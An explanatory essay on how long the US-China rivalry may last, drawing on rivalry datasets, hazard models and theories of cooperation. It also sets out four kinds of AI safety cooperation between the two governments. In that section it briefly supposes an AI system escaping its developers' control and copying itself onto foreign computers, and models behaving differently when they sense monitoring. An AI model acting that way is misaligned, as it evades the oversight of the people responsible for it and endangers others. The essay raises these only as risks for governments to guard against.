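# Which kinds of AI safety cooperation can survive a long rivalry between the United States and China

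## What a lasting rivalry is, and whether the United States and China are in one

An international rivalry is a relationship in which two states repeatedly use or threaten force against each other, or in which each sees the other as a threatening competitor. India and Pakistan have been rivals since they became independent in 1947, and the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals through the Cold War. Political scientists study rivalries as a separate subject because a few pairs of states clash repeatedly, while most never come close to fighting. Cox reports in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (2010) that, by some counts, more than half of all military disputes take place between rivals.

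American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Whether the two governments can work together against the dangers of AI depends a good deal on how hostile they will be and for how long. The two countries look like an obvious case of a lasting rivalry, but researchers who compile lists of rivalries use different criteria to decide whether one exists and when it is over, and their answers for the United States and China differ by almost half a century.

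### Counting disputes

The older method is to count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The act has to be open, deliberate and approved by a government, so a stray shell or a fishing captain's reckless maneuver does not qualify.

In *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000), Diehl and Goertz sorted pairs of states by how many disputes they had and over what period. A pair with one or two disputes has an isolated conflict, and a pair with six or more over at least twenty years has an enduring rivalry. Pairs with more than two disputes that fall short of an enduring rivalry are proto-rivalries. Diehl and Goertz found 1,166 rivalries of all three kinds since 1816 and classed 63 as enduring.

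Other researchers use different criteria. Scott Bennett, whose list Cox uses, required five disputes within 25 years and a clear issue connecting them. *The New Rivalry Dataset* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2006) extended the original count to 2001, added criteria beyond the number and timing of disputes, and lists 290 rivalries.

Counting disputes has the advantage that anyone with the same records can repeat the count, but critics object that it is circular. If "rivals" means "states that have clashed six times", a researcher who asks whether rivalry makes two states more likely to clash has already assumed the answer. Bennett's later work offers a partial solution, which is to treat a pair as rivals only once they reach the required number of disputes and to test the theory on what happens afterwards. This removes most of the problem, but it dates the start of every rivalry late, sometimes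 decades after the two governments began planning against each other. It also leaves open whether the early clashes caused the later ones or whether something else, such as a disputed border, caused them all.

A raw count also gives every episode equal weight, even when one state uses force and the other only protests, as often happens. American interventions in Haiti put the United States and Haiti on the Klein list, though it is hard to believe that anyone in Washington saw Haiti as a competitor.

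Identifying rivals by counting their clashes has another gap, the most serious one for studying cooperation. The *CBM Dataset Manual*, which covers confidence-building measures (steps such as advance notice of military exercises, meant to lower the risk of war by accident), notes that counting leaves out pairs of states that both expect violence and yet avoid it. These may be the pairs whose precautions worked, so a researcher who asks whether enemies can keep an agreement, but studies only states that kept clashing, could miss some of the successes.

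### Reading the diplomatic record

William Thompson and several co-authors identify rivals by what leaders think of each other. They say two states are in a strategic rivalry when each regards the other as a "competitive, threatening enemy", even if they never fight.

*Rivalries, War, and Trade* (2025), in which the economists Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin use Thompson's list to study trade between hostile states, sets out the list's three tests. The enmity must be mutual, with each side weighing how the other will react to what it does. Each must pose enough of a threat that war is possible. And each must see the other as a competitor of similar standing. Estonia may well think of Russia as an enemy, but the two are not rivals because they do not see each other as competitors, and the same test excludes Haiti.

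To apply the tests, Thompson and his co-authors read government statements and histories for one pair of countries at a time. When the documents show that a government is divided, they go by the views of the people in charge of foreign policy. They also sort rivalries by what the two sides are contesting: territory, influence and rank, ideology, or interference in each other's internal affairs. Many rivalries involve more than one of these, and the researchers expect those to last longer.

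This approach yields a shorter list for the same period. Thompson's 2001 list had 173 rivalries since 1816, while Klein and colleagues counted 290. *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2020* (Thompson and colleagues, 2021) has 264, but it starts more than three centuries earlier.

Because the definition of rivalry does not include fighting, a link between the two can count as a finding. Garfinkel and colleagues report that about 39 percent of the pairs that were ever rivals between 1950 and 2019 also fought each other in that period, against about half of one percent of other pairs. The other 61 percent of rival pairs did not fight in those years, but a dispute count might still have identified some of them as rivals, because the measure used here counts only fighting that caused deaths, and many militarized disputes kill nobody.

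Perceptions are also hard to judge. Two careful historians can read the same cables and disagree about whether a minister was afraid or merely annoyed. Coders also know what happened later. Someone judging what Berlin and Warsaw thought of each other in 1935 cannot set aside the German invasion of 1939, so hindsight probably brings back a little of the circularity. For China, the party's internal records for recent decades are closed, so coders have to rely mostly on public statements.

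These choices affect which cases count as rivalries. Cox describes a comparison of six rivalry datasets by Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson. The largest held 290 cases, and only 23 cases appeared in all six, although some of the cases that didn't match overlapped in part. Any figure for how long rivalries last on average therefore depends on which dataset it uses. Cox also warns that in statistical work on how rivalries end, changing the period under study can reverse a result.

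### The peace scale

A yes-or-no list also leaves out large differences within each category. The rivals include India and Pakistan, but also Colombia and Venezuela for much of the twentieth century. The non-rivals include Egypt and Israel after their peace treaty as well as the members of the European Union.

*The Peace Scale* (Klein, Goertz and Diehl, 2008) replaced a two-level scheme with five levels. *Peace data* (Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos, 2021) revised the scheme for 1900 to 2015 and found that the number of rivalries fell over that period. The scheme no longer relies on dispute counts alone to identify rivals; it also uses hostility, unresolved issues and diplomatic behaviour.

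Goertz, Diehl and colleagues, in *Tracking the Evolution of Conflict* (2023), define five levels of relationship between states. In a *severe rivalry*, the two states regard each other as enemies, fight or threaten often, and plan their foreign policy around each other. In a *lesser rivalry*, they still feel threatened and hostile and their disputes remain unresolved, but violence comes in isolated episodes. States at *negative peace*, the most common condition, are neither friends nor enemies. They have settled or softened their main quarrels, talk officially, and rarely threaten force, though each may still have a plan for war with the other. In a *warm peace*, war has become unthinkable and there are working ways to settle disputes, as between the United States and Britain after 1941. A *security community* adds deep integration and shared identity.

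Goertz and colleagues then turn the scale into a monthly score from 0 to 1,000. A severe rivalry starts at 750, a lesser one at 500, negative peace at 250, and the two friendly levels at 0. Each militarized dispute adds up to 249 points, depending on how far both sides went and how many people died, so no single crisis can push a pair into the next category. Between rivals, a dispute's effect fades over 36 months. The United States and Cuba scored 835 during the missile crisis, with 750 for the severe rivalry and 85 for a confrontation counted as non-fatal in the formula.

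The baseline rarely moves, even as crises come and go. In any given year, fewer than one in a hundred relationships change level. The researchers assumed the 36-month fade on theoretical grounds, so the scores are better evidence of the order of events than of how long hostility lasts.

### When the US-China rivalry began, paused and resumed

Goertz and colleagues classify relations between the United States and China in the first half of the twentieth century as a negative peace, with two minor confrontations in the 1920s. The Communist victory in 1949 abruptly turned this into a severe rivalry. Within about a year, American and Chinese soldiers were fighting each other in Korea, and crises followed over the small islands that Taiwan held off the Chinese coast.

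Thompson and David Dreyer also date the start of the rivalry to 1949. Their list of cases appears in a public spreadsheet that the academic who posts as svmiller compiled for *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*. They class this first rivalry as mainly ideological and secondarily a contest for rank.

The accounts differ from 1972, when President Nixon went to Beijing. Both governments wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and this mattered more than much of what divided them, although formal recognition came only in 1979. Thompson and Dreyer date the end of the rivalry to 1972 and the start of a second one to 1996, when China had been firing missiles into the waters near Taiwan and the United States sent aircraft carriers in response. This time they classify it as purely a contest for influence and rank. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* uses the same two dates and explicitly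 ties the second to the Taiwan crisis. A 2025 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues still lists the second rivalry as running from 1996 to the present.

Goertz and colleagues find no gap in the rivalry. Nixon's opening to China moved it down one step on their scale, from severe to lesser rivalry, where it stayed until their data end in 2015. Confrontations over Taiwan and the South China Sea continued after 1972 but were less frequent and less dangerous.

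Counting disputes gives a less clear answer. The United States and China easily meet the threshold of six disputes in twenty years, since their clashes began in 1950 and were still happening in this century. Whether those disputes count as one rivalry or two depends on how long a gap a dataset allows before treating a rivalry as over. Cox identifies the way datasets link disputes over time as one of the main reasons they disagree.

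The pause in the middle years looks real, judging by what the two governments thought. A chapter published by Brookings (2020) describes how the Clinton administration came to speak of China as a possible strategic partner, because neither country then seemed a serious security threat to the other. The relationship in those years fails Thompson's second test outright. The chapter also suggests that 1996 is slightly early as a date for the rivalry's restart. Washington did some modest hedging in 1996 and 1997 by strengthening its Asian alliances, but in the mid-1990s China's means were still too limited to raise fears of an equal competitor, and Thompson's third test requires rivals to be in the same league. The Taiwan crisis is a convenient marker, but the change of mind probably took several years.

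The case for a single unbroken rivalry is that the issues behind it never went away. Taiwan's status was unresolved in 1972 and still is. Goertz and colleagues define negative peace as requiring that major disagreements be settled or at least softened, and the disagreement over Taiwan may never have been.

The choice changes the rivalry's age considerably.

| Way of dating | Runs from | Age in 2026 |
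|---|---|---|
| Goertz and colleagues, rivalry at either level | 1949, unbroken | 77 years |
| First fighting between the two armies, in Korea | 1950 | 76 years |
| Goertz and colleagues, lesser rivalry only | 1972, if the level has not changed since 2015 | 54 years |
| Thompson and co-authors, both rivalries added together | 1949 to 1972, then 1996 | 53 years |
| Thompson and co-authors, current rivalry only | 1996 | 30 years |

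A 30-year rivalry is still a lasting one by any of these standards, and no method dates its start to the 2018 tariffs, as many newspaper accounts would. But a 77-year rivalry has continued through Mao's death, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the whole period of engagement, while a 30-year one is the second period of rivalry between the two countries, after a long truce. The rivalry's age also matters for forecasting, because the chance that a rivalry ends in a given year may depend on how long it has already lasted.

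The date also determines what counts as evidence. Washington and Beijing signed a science and technology agreement in 1979 and cooperated extensively under it. The early years of that work are an example of cooperation surviving inside a rivalry if the rivalry had only softened, but not if it had stopped. It is safer to rely on neither label. Thompson's list and the peace scale both show easier relations in the two decades after 1972 than in the two before, so an arrangement that did well in those years has passed only a mild test.

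The hostility is plain today. Rudolf (2020), of the German research institute SWP, described the two countries as seeing each other as potential military adversaries and planning their operations accordingly. Rudolf also saw ideological antagonism adding to their contest for status, lately more on the American side. By Thompson's logic, that would make the rivalry broader than the one coded in 1996, and so harder to end. Goertz and colleagues speculated that their scores would be higher after 2015 if their data extended that far. By their definitions, the pair combines the mutual military planning of a severe rivalry with the rare violence of a lesser one.

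### Four kinds of AI safety cooperation

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse, or a system acting against its operators' wishes. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a pathogen. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it.

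Two governments can cooperate on AI safety in four ways, which ask very different things of them.

The two countries can **warn each other**. If an AI system in one country escaped its developers' control and began copying itself onto foreign computers, that country's government could tell the other at once over a line agreed on beforehand. Its military could also explain that an approaching automated drone had malfunctioned and was not attacking. The sender reveals that something has gone wrong, and perhaps a little about the system involved.

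They can **share knowledge** about making AI safer, such as how to run an evaluation, how to stop a model from answering questions about nerve agents, and how to notice that a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest it is being monitored. This is difficult because safety knowledge usually has other uses. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon.

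They can **agree on rules of behaviour**, which restrict what either side does with AI but not how powerful its systems become. One such rule is a promise that humans, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Another would be a promise not to use AI to attack the other's hospitals or power grid. The two governments have held official talks on AI since 2024, and have come closest to a common position on rules of this kind.

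The two states can also **limit capabilities**. A treaty might cap the compute used to train any single model, or forbid training beyond some level of ability until both sides have adequate safeguards. This is by far the most demanding option, since a state that complied while the other cheated could fall behind in a technology that both think decisive.

The four kinds of cooperation overlap somewhat. A shared evaluation is knowledge when engineers exchange it, but becomes a means of inspection once a treaty depends on the result. Governments negotiate all four kinds in meetings between officials, so those meetings are not a fifth kind. Conversations among private experts, known as track II dialogue, can help prepare for those negotiations but bind nobody. Chip sales between the two countries and joint work on more powerful models are not AI safety cooperation.

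A limit on compute would be easier to verify than a limit on what models can do. Chips sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so each country has some hope of estimating how many the other is running. A model's abilities are much harder to see from outside, and a government could hide them by keeping the model from being tested.

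## How rivalries begin, persist and end: the statistical findings

Most pairs of states that clash do so once or twice. Diehl and Goertz counted 1,166 rivalries from 1816 to 1992, of which 880 were isolated conflicts, 223 were proto-rivalries and only 63, about 5 percent, were enduring.

Those 63 rivalries account for somewhat under half of the disputes in the period and about half of the wars. More than half of the rivalries led to war at least once, while isolated conflicts led to war much less often.

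About one in twenty pairs that had a first dispute went on to an enduring rivalry. Among the 286 pairs that got past a second dispute, more than one in five did. Each clash may make the next more likely, or the pairs with the worst quarrels may simply have kept clashing. The counts are consistent with both explanations. The figure of 63 enduring rivalries is probably a little low, because a pair that began fighting in the 1980s had no time to reach the twenty-year mark before the records stop.

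### The punctuated equilibrium model

Diehl and Goertz drew on evolutionary biology to explain why some rivalries last so long. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that species stay much the same for long stretches and change in short bursts, a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium.

In the model, a rivalry begins when a large upheaval unsettles relations between two states and a serious quarrel follows. Within a few years, each government has settled on a policy towards the other. Its army plans for that enemy, officials build careers on the threat, and politicians learn that looking soft hurts them politically. Hostility then stays near the same level for decades, with crises that flare up and subside. The rivalry ends when another upheaval disrupts this pattern on at least one side.

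Paul Hensel set out the main alternative in *An Evolutionary Approach to the Study of Interstate Rivalry* (1999). He argues that a rivalry grows out of the history between two states, as each clash leaves grievances that make another more likely. In his account, hostility doesn't lock in early, and relations can also improve gradually.

The disagreement matters for whether cooperation on AI can be expected to improve relations between Washington and Beijing. If hostility changes in small steps, a successful agreement might reduce it a little each year. But if Diehl and Goertz are right, hostility probably won't fall until a major event occurs, so an agreement has to work at the current level of hostility.

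Diehl and Goertz scored the severity of each dispute and looked for a trend between a rivalry's first dispute and its last. Later disputes should be more severe than earlier ones if tension built up gradually, and milder if rivals slowly tired of each other. Most enduring rivalries showed neither pattern. Each had a typical severity, which they call its basic rivalry level, and individual disputes varied around it.

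This is decent evidence against a steady build-up, but weaker evidence that nothing changed. A pair of states can qualify as an enduring rivalry with six disputes, and six data points would reveal only a steep trend.

Historians' accounts of the great powers also show more change in hostility than the dispute scores do. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, describes Britain and Germany as competitors with limited hostility from 1871 to 1889. An open German challenge followed, and then a "brittle peace" that lasted until 1913. The study describes the rivalry between China and the Soviet Union as increasingly unstable from 1956, unstable from 1969 to 1989, and stable from then until 2001. Neither rivalry settled early into a constant level of hostility. Dispute scores could miss such changes because two states may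 come to fear each other much more without their armies clashing more severely.

The US-China record fits the model somewhat better, with a single drop on the peace scale around 1972 and a long plateau after it. But Goertz and Diehl helped build that scale, and the plateau is partly a result of its design, which keeps any single crisis from moving a pair of countries between levels.

### Political shocks

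The upheavals in the model are political shocks, which are large, sudden changes in the world or inside one of the two states. *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (Goertz and Diehl, 1995) compares the dates when enduring rivalries started and ended with the dates of five types of shock: world wars, transfers of territory, changes in the international distribution of power, civil wars, and national independence. World wars, civil wars and independence had the strongest effects.

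They concluded that shocks are a "modest necessary condition" for rivalries to begin and end. The condition is modest because some rivalries began or ended with no shock around that time. Most rivalries that ended did so after a shock, but we can infer very little from this about how many shocks passed without ending a rivalry.

Shocks are not always enough to end a rivalry. In the 1920s and 1930s Peru tried to end its rivalries with Chile, Colombia and Ecuador. It settled its main disputes with Chile and Colombia, but its border dispute with Ecuador lasted into the 1990s, even though all four countries went through the same world depression and, later, the same world war.

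Shocks are also easy to find if the search covers enough years. If a researcher counts any shock in the ten years before a rivalry ended, the two world wars alone cover 1914 to 1928 and 1939 to 1955, nearly a fifth of the years from 1816 to 1992. Once civil wars in either country, border changes and shifts in power are added, many pairs of states are hardly ever more than ten years from a shock. Researchers therefore need to test whether rivalries end more often after shocks than at other times. Goertz and Diehl did this with event history analysis, a set of methods for estimating how various factors change the chance that something ends at a given time.

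The history of the United States and China fits the theory only in part. As the theory would lead us to expect, the rivalry began abruptly in 1949, after a civil war, and returned, by Thompson's dating, five years after the Soviet collapse. The thaw of 1972 is harder to explain. No world war had just ended, neither country had just become independent, and neither had a civil war in the usual sense, though China had been through the violence of the Cultural Revolution. The growth of Soviet power could count as a change in the distribution of power, but the theory is hard to disprove if researchers can choose the shock after seeing the outcome.

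Even when a shock helps to end a rivalry, it is not enough by itself. *How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, 2013) examined 32 attempts to calm relations in ten hot spots, from Egypt and Israel to the two Koreas. Where attempts succeeded, a shock had overcome the inertia of existing policy, and leaders had come to see the other side as less threatening or less of a competitor. One side then made a conciliatory move, the other responded positively, and both kept working to improve relations after the hostilities stopped. Most of these were regional conflicts, so the sequence may differ for two great powers. Still, it suggests that a government that wants to use a shock to end a rivalry has to be ready to respond to the other side, and to keep responding for years.

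A shock may also leave a rivalry unchanged. Mazarr and colleagues consider a rivalry stable when both sides accept a shared status quo and the relationship can absorb shocks and return to where it was. Such stability should make war less likely, but a rivalry that absorbs crises well may also last longer.

Shocks are hard to use for forecasting. The Cold War rivalry that had organised world politics ended abruptly, as Rasler and colleagues recall, and left analysts and officials without their main guide to how the world worked. The shocks with the strongest statistical record, such as world wars and civil wars, are also ones that no sensible government would cause in order to bring about AI safety cooperation.

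### Whether rivalries weaken with age

If rivalries ended only because of unpredictable shocks, and those shocks came at a steady rate, a rivalry that had lasted fifty years would be as likely to end next year as one that had lasted ten.

Researchers test this with a hazard model, a method that medical statisticians also use to study how long patients survive. The hazard rate is the chance that something which has lasted until now will end in the next year. It can rise with age, as it does for people after childhood, or fall, as it does for new restaurants, because many close in their first years and those that survive are usually sound. Hazard models can also include ongoing rivalries, because a rivalry's current age is the minimum for its total length.

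A common choice is the Weibull model, which has two settings. The scale, λ, stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and the shape, k, determines whether the hazard rises or falls with age. The share of cases that last at least t years is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

and the hazard at age t is

h(t) = (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1).

The hazard rises with age when k is above 1, falls when k is below 1, and stays the same when k is 1.

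Bennett (1998), in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, fitted a Weibull model to 63 enduring rivalries to test several explanations of why rivalries end against each other. Other scholars had tested these explanations separately. Bennett combined them in one model, in which leaders bargain with each other while pursuing several goals at once. The factors were security concerns, the importance of the disputed issue, democracy and democratization, regime changes, and political shocks.

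Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the issue were the most likely causes of rivalries ending. The results for shocks and security concerns depended on how Bennett measured them. This weakens the case for a theory built on shocks but doesn't refute it, because regime changes are also upheavals, and another researcher could classify some of what Bennett counted under domestic politics as shocks.

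Bennett also found that a rivalry becomes much more likely to end soon as it ages. If that is right, random shocks alone don't explain why rivalries end. Perhaps the burdens of rivalry build up, or the generation that remembers the original quarrel dies.

Part of this pattern could come from the twenty-year rule for enduring rivalries. If the clock starts at the first dispute, no listed rivalry can end in its first twenty years, so the hazard of ending will seem to climb even if age has no effect. Bennett's later practice of starting the clock only when a pair qualifies helps here too. Another bias works in the opposite direction. Easy rivalries end first and leave the stubborn ones behind, which makes the hazard look as if it falls with age. A strong rise despite this second bias is therefore more convincing.

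Researchers also disagree about how to decide when a rivalry has ended. Diehl and Goertz treat one as over after enough years without a dispute, usually ten to fifteen. In *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816–1992* (1997), Bennett objected that two states may go fifteen years without a clash while their quarrel continues, or have a minor naval incident years after making peace. Bennett preferred to look for evidence that the two sides had resolved the issue, such as a treaty or a public renunciation of a claim.

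The choice of dating rule can move a rivalry's end by many years, which also affects the findings on shocks. Egypt and Israel last went to war in 1973 and signed their peace treaty in 1979, so a researcher matching shocks to endings would look for causes in different years depending on the date used. The two rules disagree about whether the US-China rivalry ended in the 1980s, because the decade was quiet but Taiwan's status stayed unresolved.

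### Changes in who keeps a leader in power

Rooney's *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) starts from the idea that a rivalry benefits some groups in a country and hurts others. Generals and arms makers may gain, for example, while exporters lose. A leader's policy reflects the groups that keep that leader in office, so a rivalry can lose political support when a new leader depends on different groups.

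Earlier researchers had used regime transitions, such as a change from dictatorship to democracy, as a proxy for changes in leaders' sources of support. Rooney argues that this is a poor proxy because a country can change its ruling coalition without changing its constitution. Using data that record changes in leaders' sources of support directly, Rooney found that rivalries were much more likely to end after such a change. Regime transitions had a separate effect.

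This is less hopeful for the United States and China than it sounds. In the United States, a new support coalition ordinarily comes to power when the White House changes parties, which has happened five times since 1996 (in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025). The rivalry outlasted all five changes, probably because both parties' supporters have become wary of China. In China, every leader since 1949 has come to power through the Communist Party. Even a large increase in the chance of a rivalry ending can also leave that chance small. If it is 1.7 percent in an ordinary year, tripling it gives about 5 percent.

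Rooney's result is still useful for timing. If rivalries are most open to change when a new coalition takes power, the early months of an administration are a good time to make proposals to the other side. By the same reasoning, existing arrangements are at risk in those months, because their defenders may just have left office.

### How rivalries have ended

Statistical models estimate when a rivalry might end but give little information about how. Michael Mazarr, the lead researcher on the RAND study of stability, discusses how in *Imagining the endgame of the US-China rivalry*, an essay for the magazine Engelsberg Ideas. He draws on RAND research that identified seven ways great powers have moved from rivalry to a better relationship, and considers which could apply to the United States and China.

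| How the rivalry ended | Example | Mazarr's view for the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Conquest and occupation | The Second World War | Ruled out |
| Defeat in a major war, without occupation | Germany in the First World War | Ruled out |
| Political transformation, revolution or instability | The Soviet Union | Possible ingredient |
| Break-up of the state | The Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires | Not discussed |
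| Acceptance of a lesser rank | The Netherlands | Ruled out |
| Leaving the rivalry to face another threat | Britain and France, facing Germany | Possible ingredient |
| Easing out because it serves national interests better | Britain and the rising United States | Possible ingredient |

Mazarr excludes the two endings through war because they would be disasters, and the ending in which one country accepts a lesser rank because both are too large and too ambitious. He hopes for some mixture of the three endings he considers possible. He also advises Washington against pushing for regime change in Beijing, because he thinks this would strengthen the hardliners there. An ending like the Soviet one would therefore have to come from inside China.

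The historian James Lacey of the US Marine Corps University groups the endings differently. According to The National Interest's *How Does Great Power Competition End?*, he looked at great-power rivalries going back to the ancient world and found four usual outcomes: one side wins peacefully, one side wins violently, the two unite against a third power, or both lose. Neither list gives the number of rivalries that ended in each way, so neither can be used to estimate the odds.

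Both lists include rivals who turn to face a common enemy, which is the ending most relevant to AI. Mazarr suggests that the greater threat could be environmental, social or technological rather than a state. By that reasoning, a dangerous enough AI system might end the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, as the threat from Germany did for London and Paris. But the example on the RAND list involves a hostile country, and there is no comparable case of two great powers giving up a rivalry because of a danger that did not come from a state.

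The thaw of 1972 also shows that a common enemy may end a rivalry only temporarily, since the United States and China began drifting back into rivalry within a few years after the Soviet Union stopped being their common enemy. Hostility doesn't always return, as Britain and France stayed on good terms long after Germany stopped threatening them. But by then they had also settled their main colonial disputes, and the United States and China have never settled their dispute over Taiwan.

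### A worked example: the chance of twenty more years

Great-power rivalries since 1816 have lasted about 60 years on average, and only three lasted a century, according to figures from *How Rivalries End* reported in Mazarr's essay. People planning AI cooperation can use this average as a starting point for estimating how long the US-China rivalry will last. Mazarr notes that the rivalry has already outlasted the average if it began in 1949. If it began when relations worsened around 2010, it had lasted about a quarter of the average when he wrote.

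How much longer a rivalry is likely to last depends on how its chance of ending changes with age, so we can't conclude that a rivalry dating from 1949 is overdue to end, or that one dating from 2010 has 44 years left. The calculation below illustrates this with an assumed curve that nobody has fitted to great-power rivalries.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard of a rivalry ending of 1 in 60 a year, which gives an average length of 60 years. The chance of lasting another 20 years is then exp(−20/60), or about 72 percent, regardless of when the rivalry began.

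If Bennett is right, the hazard rises with age. A Weibull curve with a shape of 1.5 gives a moderate rise, and a scale of 66.5 years keeps the average at 60. If the US-China rivalry began in 1949, it is 77 years old in 2026. On this curve, about 29 percent of rivalries reach 77 years and about 17 percent reach 97. Dividing the second share by the first gives the rivalry about a 60 percent chance of lasting until 2046.

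| Assumption | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within a year | Chance of lasting until 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | any | 1.7% | 72% |
| Rising hazard, began in 2010 | 16 years | 1.1% | 76% |
| Rising hazard, began in 1996 | 30 years | 1.5% | 71% |
| Rising hazard, began in 1949 | 77 years | 2.4% | 60% |

Of the three starting dates, 1996 is probably the best one to compare with the average, because it is Thompson's date and Thompson co-wrote *How Rivalries End*. Comparing his team's 60-year average with an unbroken rivalry since 1949 mixes two definitions of rivalry.

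These chances also depend on how the hazard of a rivalry ending changes with its age. If the hazard rose more steeply (a shape of 2), a rivalry that began in 1949 would have only a 47 percent chance of lasting until 2046, and one that began in 2010 would have an 80 percent chance. If the hazard fell with age (a shape of 0.7), the older rivalry would be more likely to last, with a 78 percent chance compared with 70 percent for the younger one.

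Over shorter periods the assumptions matter much less. The rivalry has a 92 percent chance of lasting another five years with a constant hazard, and an 88 to 94 percent chance with the rising hazard in the table, depending on the starting date. Many of the AI decisions that people worry about most will probably fall within those five years, so anyone designing an agreement to cover them should assume that the two countries will still be rivals.

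### Why these estimates are weak

There have been few great-power rivalries because there have been few great powers. If the 60-year average came from, say, 20 finished rivalries, each with the same chance of ending every year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true average would run from about 40 to 98 years. The chance of a rivalry lasting another 20 years would then be between about 61 and 82 percent. These ranges don't include uncertainty about starting dates or the shape of the survival curve.

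Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent. Germany's rivalries with Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union all ended, in the form they then had, with its defeat in 1945, and Japan's rivalry with the United States ended the same way that year. For forecasting, these five endings are closer to one, even if a table lists them separately.

Nuclear weapons make conquest and outright defeat, which ended several earlier rivalries, close to impossible between the United States and China. The chance of their rivalry ending in any given year may therefore be lower than the historical average. Bennett found signs that some causes of endings worked differently before and after the Second World War, which is a reason for caution in pooling the two periods, but splitting them leaves even fewer cases in each.

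An AI breakthrough that gave one country a large lead would change the distribution of power, one of the shocks that Goertz and Diehl tested. Such changes were not among the shocks with the strongest effects, but the ones they studied came from industry, armies and population, which usually take years to build. AI could shift power much faster. That might end the rivalry by leaving one side unable to compete, or it might make the side that was falling behind more willing to take risks. These datasets can't be used to estimate the odds of either outcome, because none of the rivalries they record since 1816 was between two states building powerful AI.

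## Why rivals cooperate on some matters and not on others

If the United States and China will probably still be rivals in five years, an AI agreement has to work while they are hostile. General facts about a rivalry are little help in predicting whether an agreement will work. Mazarr and colleagues listed 21 factors that might keep a rivalry stable and ran statistical tests on two centuries of cases, but no variable consistently predicted which rivalries led to war. Research on the narrower question of why two hostile governments sign one agreement and refuse another has made more progress.

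### What a leader risks at home

*When Doves Cry* (Colaresi 2004) used event history analysis to study how long leaders stayed in office between 1950 and 1990. Leaders who offered a rival cooperation and got nothing back ("doves") were more likely to lose power than those who took a harder line ("hawks"). This gives each leader a reason not to go first, which helps keep the rivalry going.

Leaders who make such offers may also have been in trouble already. A government that is losing a war or running out of money has more reason to seek a settlement, and its leader is more likely to fall whatever the rival does. Statistical controls can remove some of this effect but probably not all.

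The finding also applies better to Washington than to Beijing. *To Agree or Not to Agree*, an article in *International Security*, notes that existing work on hawks and doves focuses on leaders who answer to voters, although most rivalries include at least one leader who faces no real electoral check. A Chinese leader doesn't answer to voters but could lose the backing of senior party colleagues, whose opinions outsiders can hardly observe.

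The penalty Colaresi describes falls on leaders whose cooperation the rival doesn't return, so the order of moves matters. If two governments announce a hotline on the same day, both leaders get cooperation in return. An American president who published safety research and invited China to do the same would risk the penalty, because China might not reciprocate.

Domestic politics can also help rivals cooperate. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by leadership transitions or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

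### Whether disasters bring rivals together

The public may sometimes punish leaders for staying hostile to a rival. Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) argue in *Avalanches and Olive Branches* that this can happen after a natural disaster, when people feel compassion for the rival country. They analysed the content of public statements and tracked changes over time in two rivalries, Greece with Turkey and India with Pakistan. Greece and Turkey drew closer after both suffered earthquakes in 1999. India and Pakistan did not reconcile, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to violence between religious or ethnic groups, which reduces public support for helping the other side.

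With only two cases, it is hard to separate the effect of communal violence from that of their other differences, including the dispute over Kashmir. The Greek and Turkish foreign ministers had also started talking before the earthquakes.

Other researchers expect disasters to worsen rivalries. *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry* (2022) argues that disasters, as political shocks, are more likely to increase conflict, partly because they strain a state's ability to protect its people. *Disaster diplomacy in Jammu and Kashmir*, a long-term history of that region, did not find that disasters had started or ended violent conflict there, though some had short-term effects. Ide, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *De-escalation and Diplomacy*, argue that disasters can reduce the risk of conflict in the Indo-Pacific, but perhaps only temporarily. Most plausibly, a disaster can speed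 up a reconciliation that has already begun but rarely starts one.

A serious AI accident might not bring Washington and Beijing together, because people could blame the system's developer, whereas nobody is to blame for an earthquake. If that developer were in the rival country, people would be more likely to feel anger than compassion. An accident might still help officials finish an agreement they had already drafted.

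Outside mediators may face a similar limit. If Diehl and Goertz are right that hostility returns to a typical level after each clash, a mediator could postpone the next clash without making the two sides less hostile.

### Who gains more

Even when both governments would gain from an agreement, one may refuse because the other would gain more. Political scientists call this the problem of relative gains. Joseph Grieco put it in a formula in 1988:

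U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, an agreement is worth V − k(W − V) to a state, where V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap. Suppose an agreement would give one country 4 and its rival 10. If k is 0.5, the agreement is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 to the first country, so it signs. If k is 1, the agreement is worth −2, so the country refuses, even though it would have gained 4. Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies and high between enemies.

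Grieco's main evidence came from trade rules between the United States and the European Community, where cooperation was uneven even among allies. These cases provide little direct evidence about cooperation between enemies.

Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that concern about which side gains more obstructs cooperation most when there are only two states of similar size. The problem shrinks quickly as more states take part, because losing ground to any one partner then matters less. Adding states would help little with AI, because the United States and China are so far ahead of everyone else.

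Robert Powell argued that states mind a rival gaining more from cooperation only when the rival could later use that advantage against them by force. In Powell's model, cooperation fails when war would do so little damage that a state might choose it, but the same two states can cooperate when war would be very destructive. Nuclear weapons would make war between the United States and China extremely destructive, so by this reasoning the two should be able to reach some agreements that benefit one more than the other. Such agreements would be harder to reach if one side thought AI could help it destroy or disable the other's nuclear forces.

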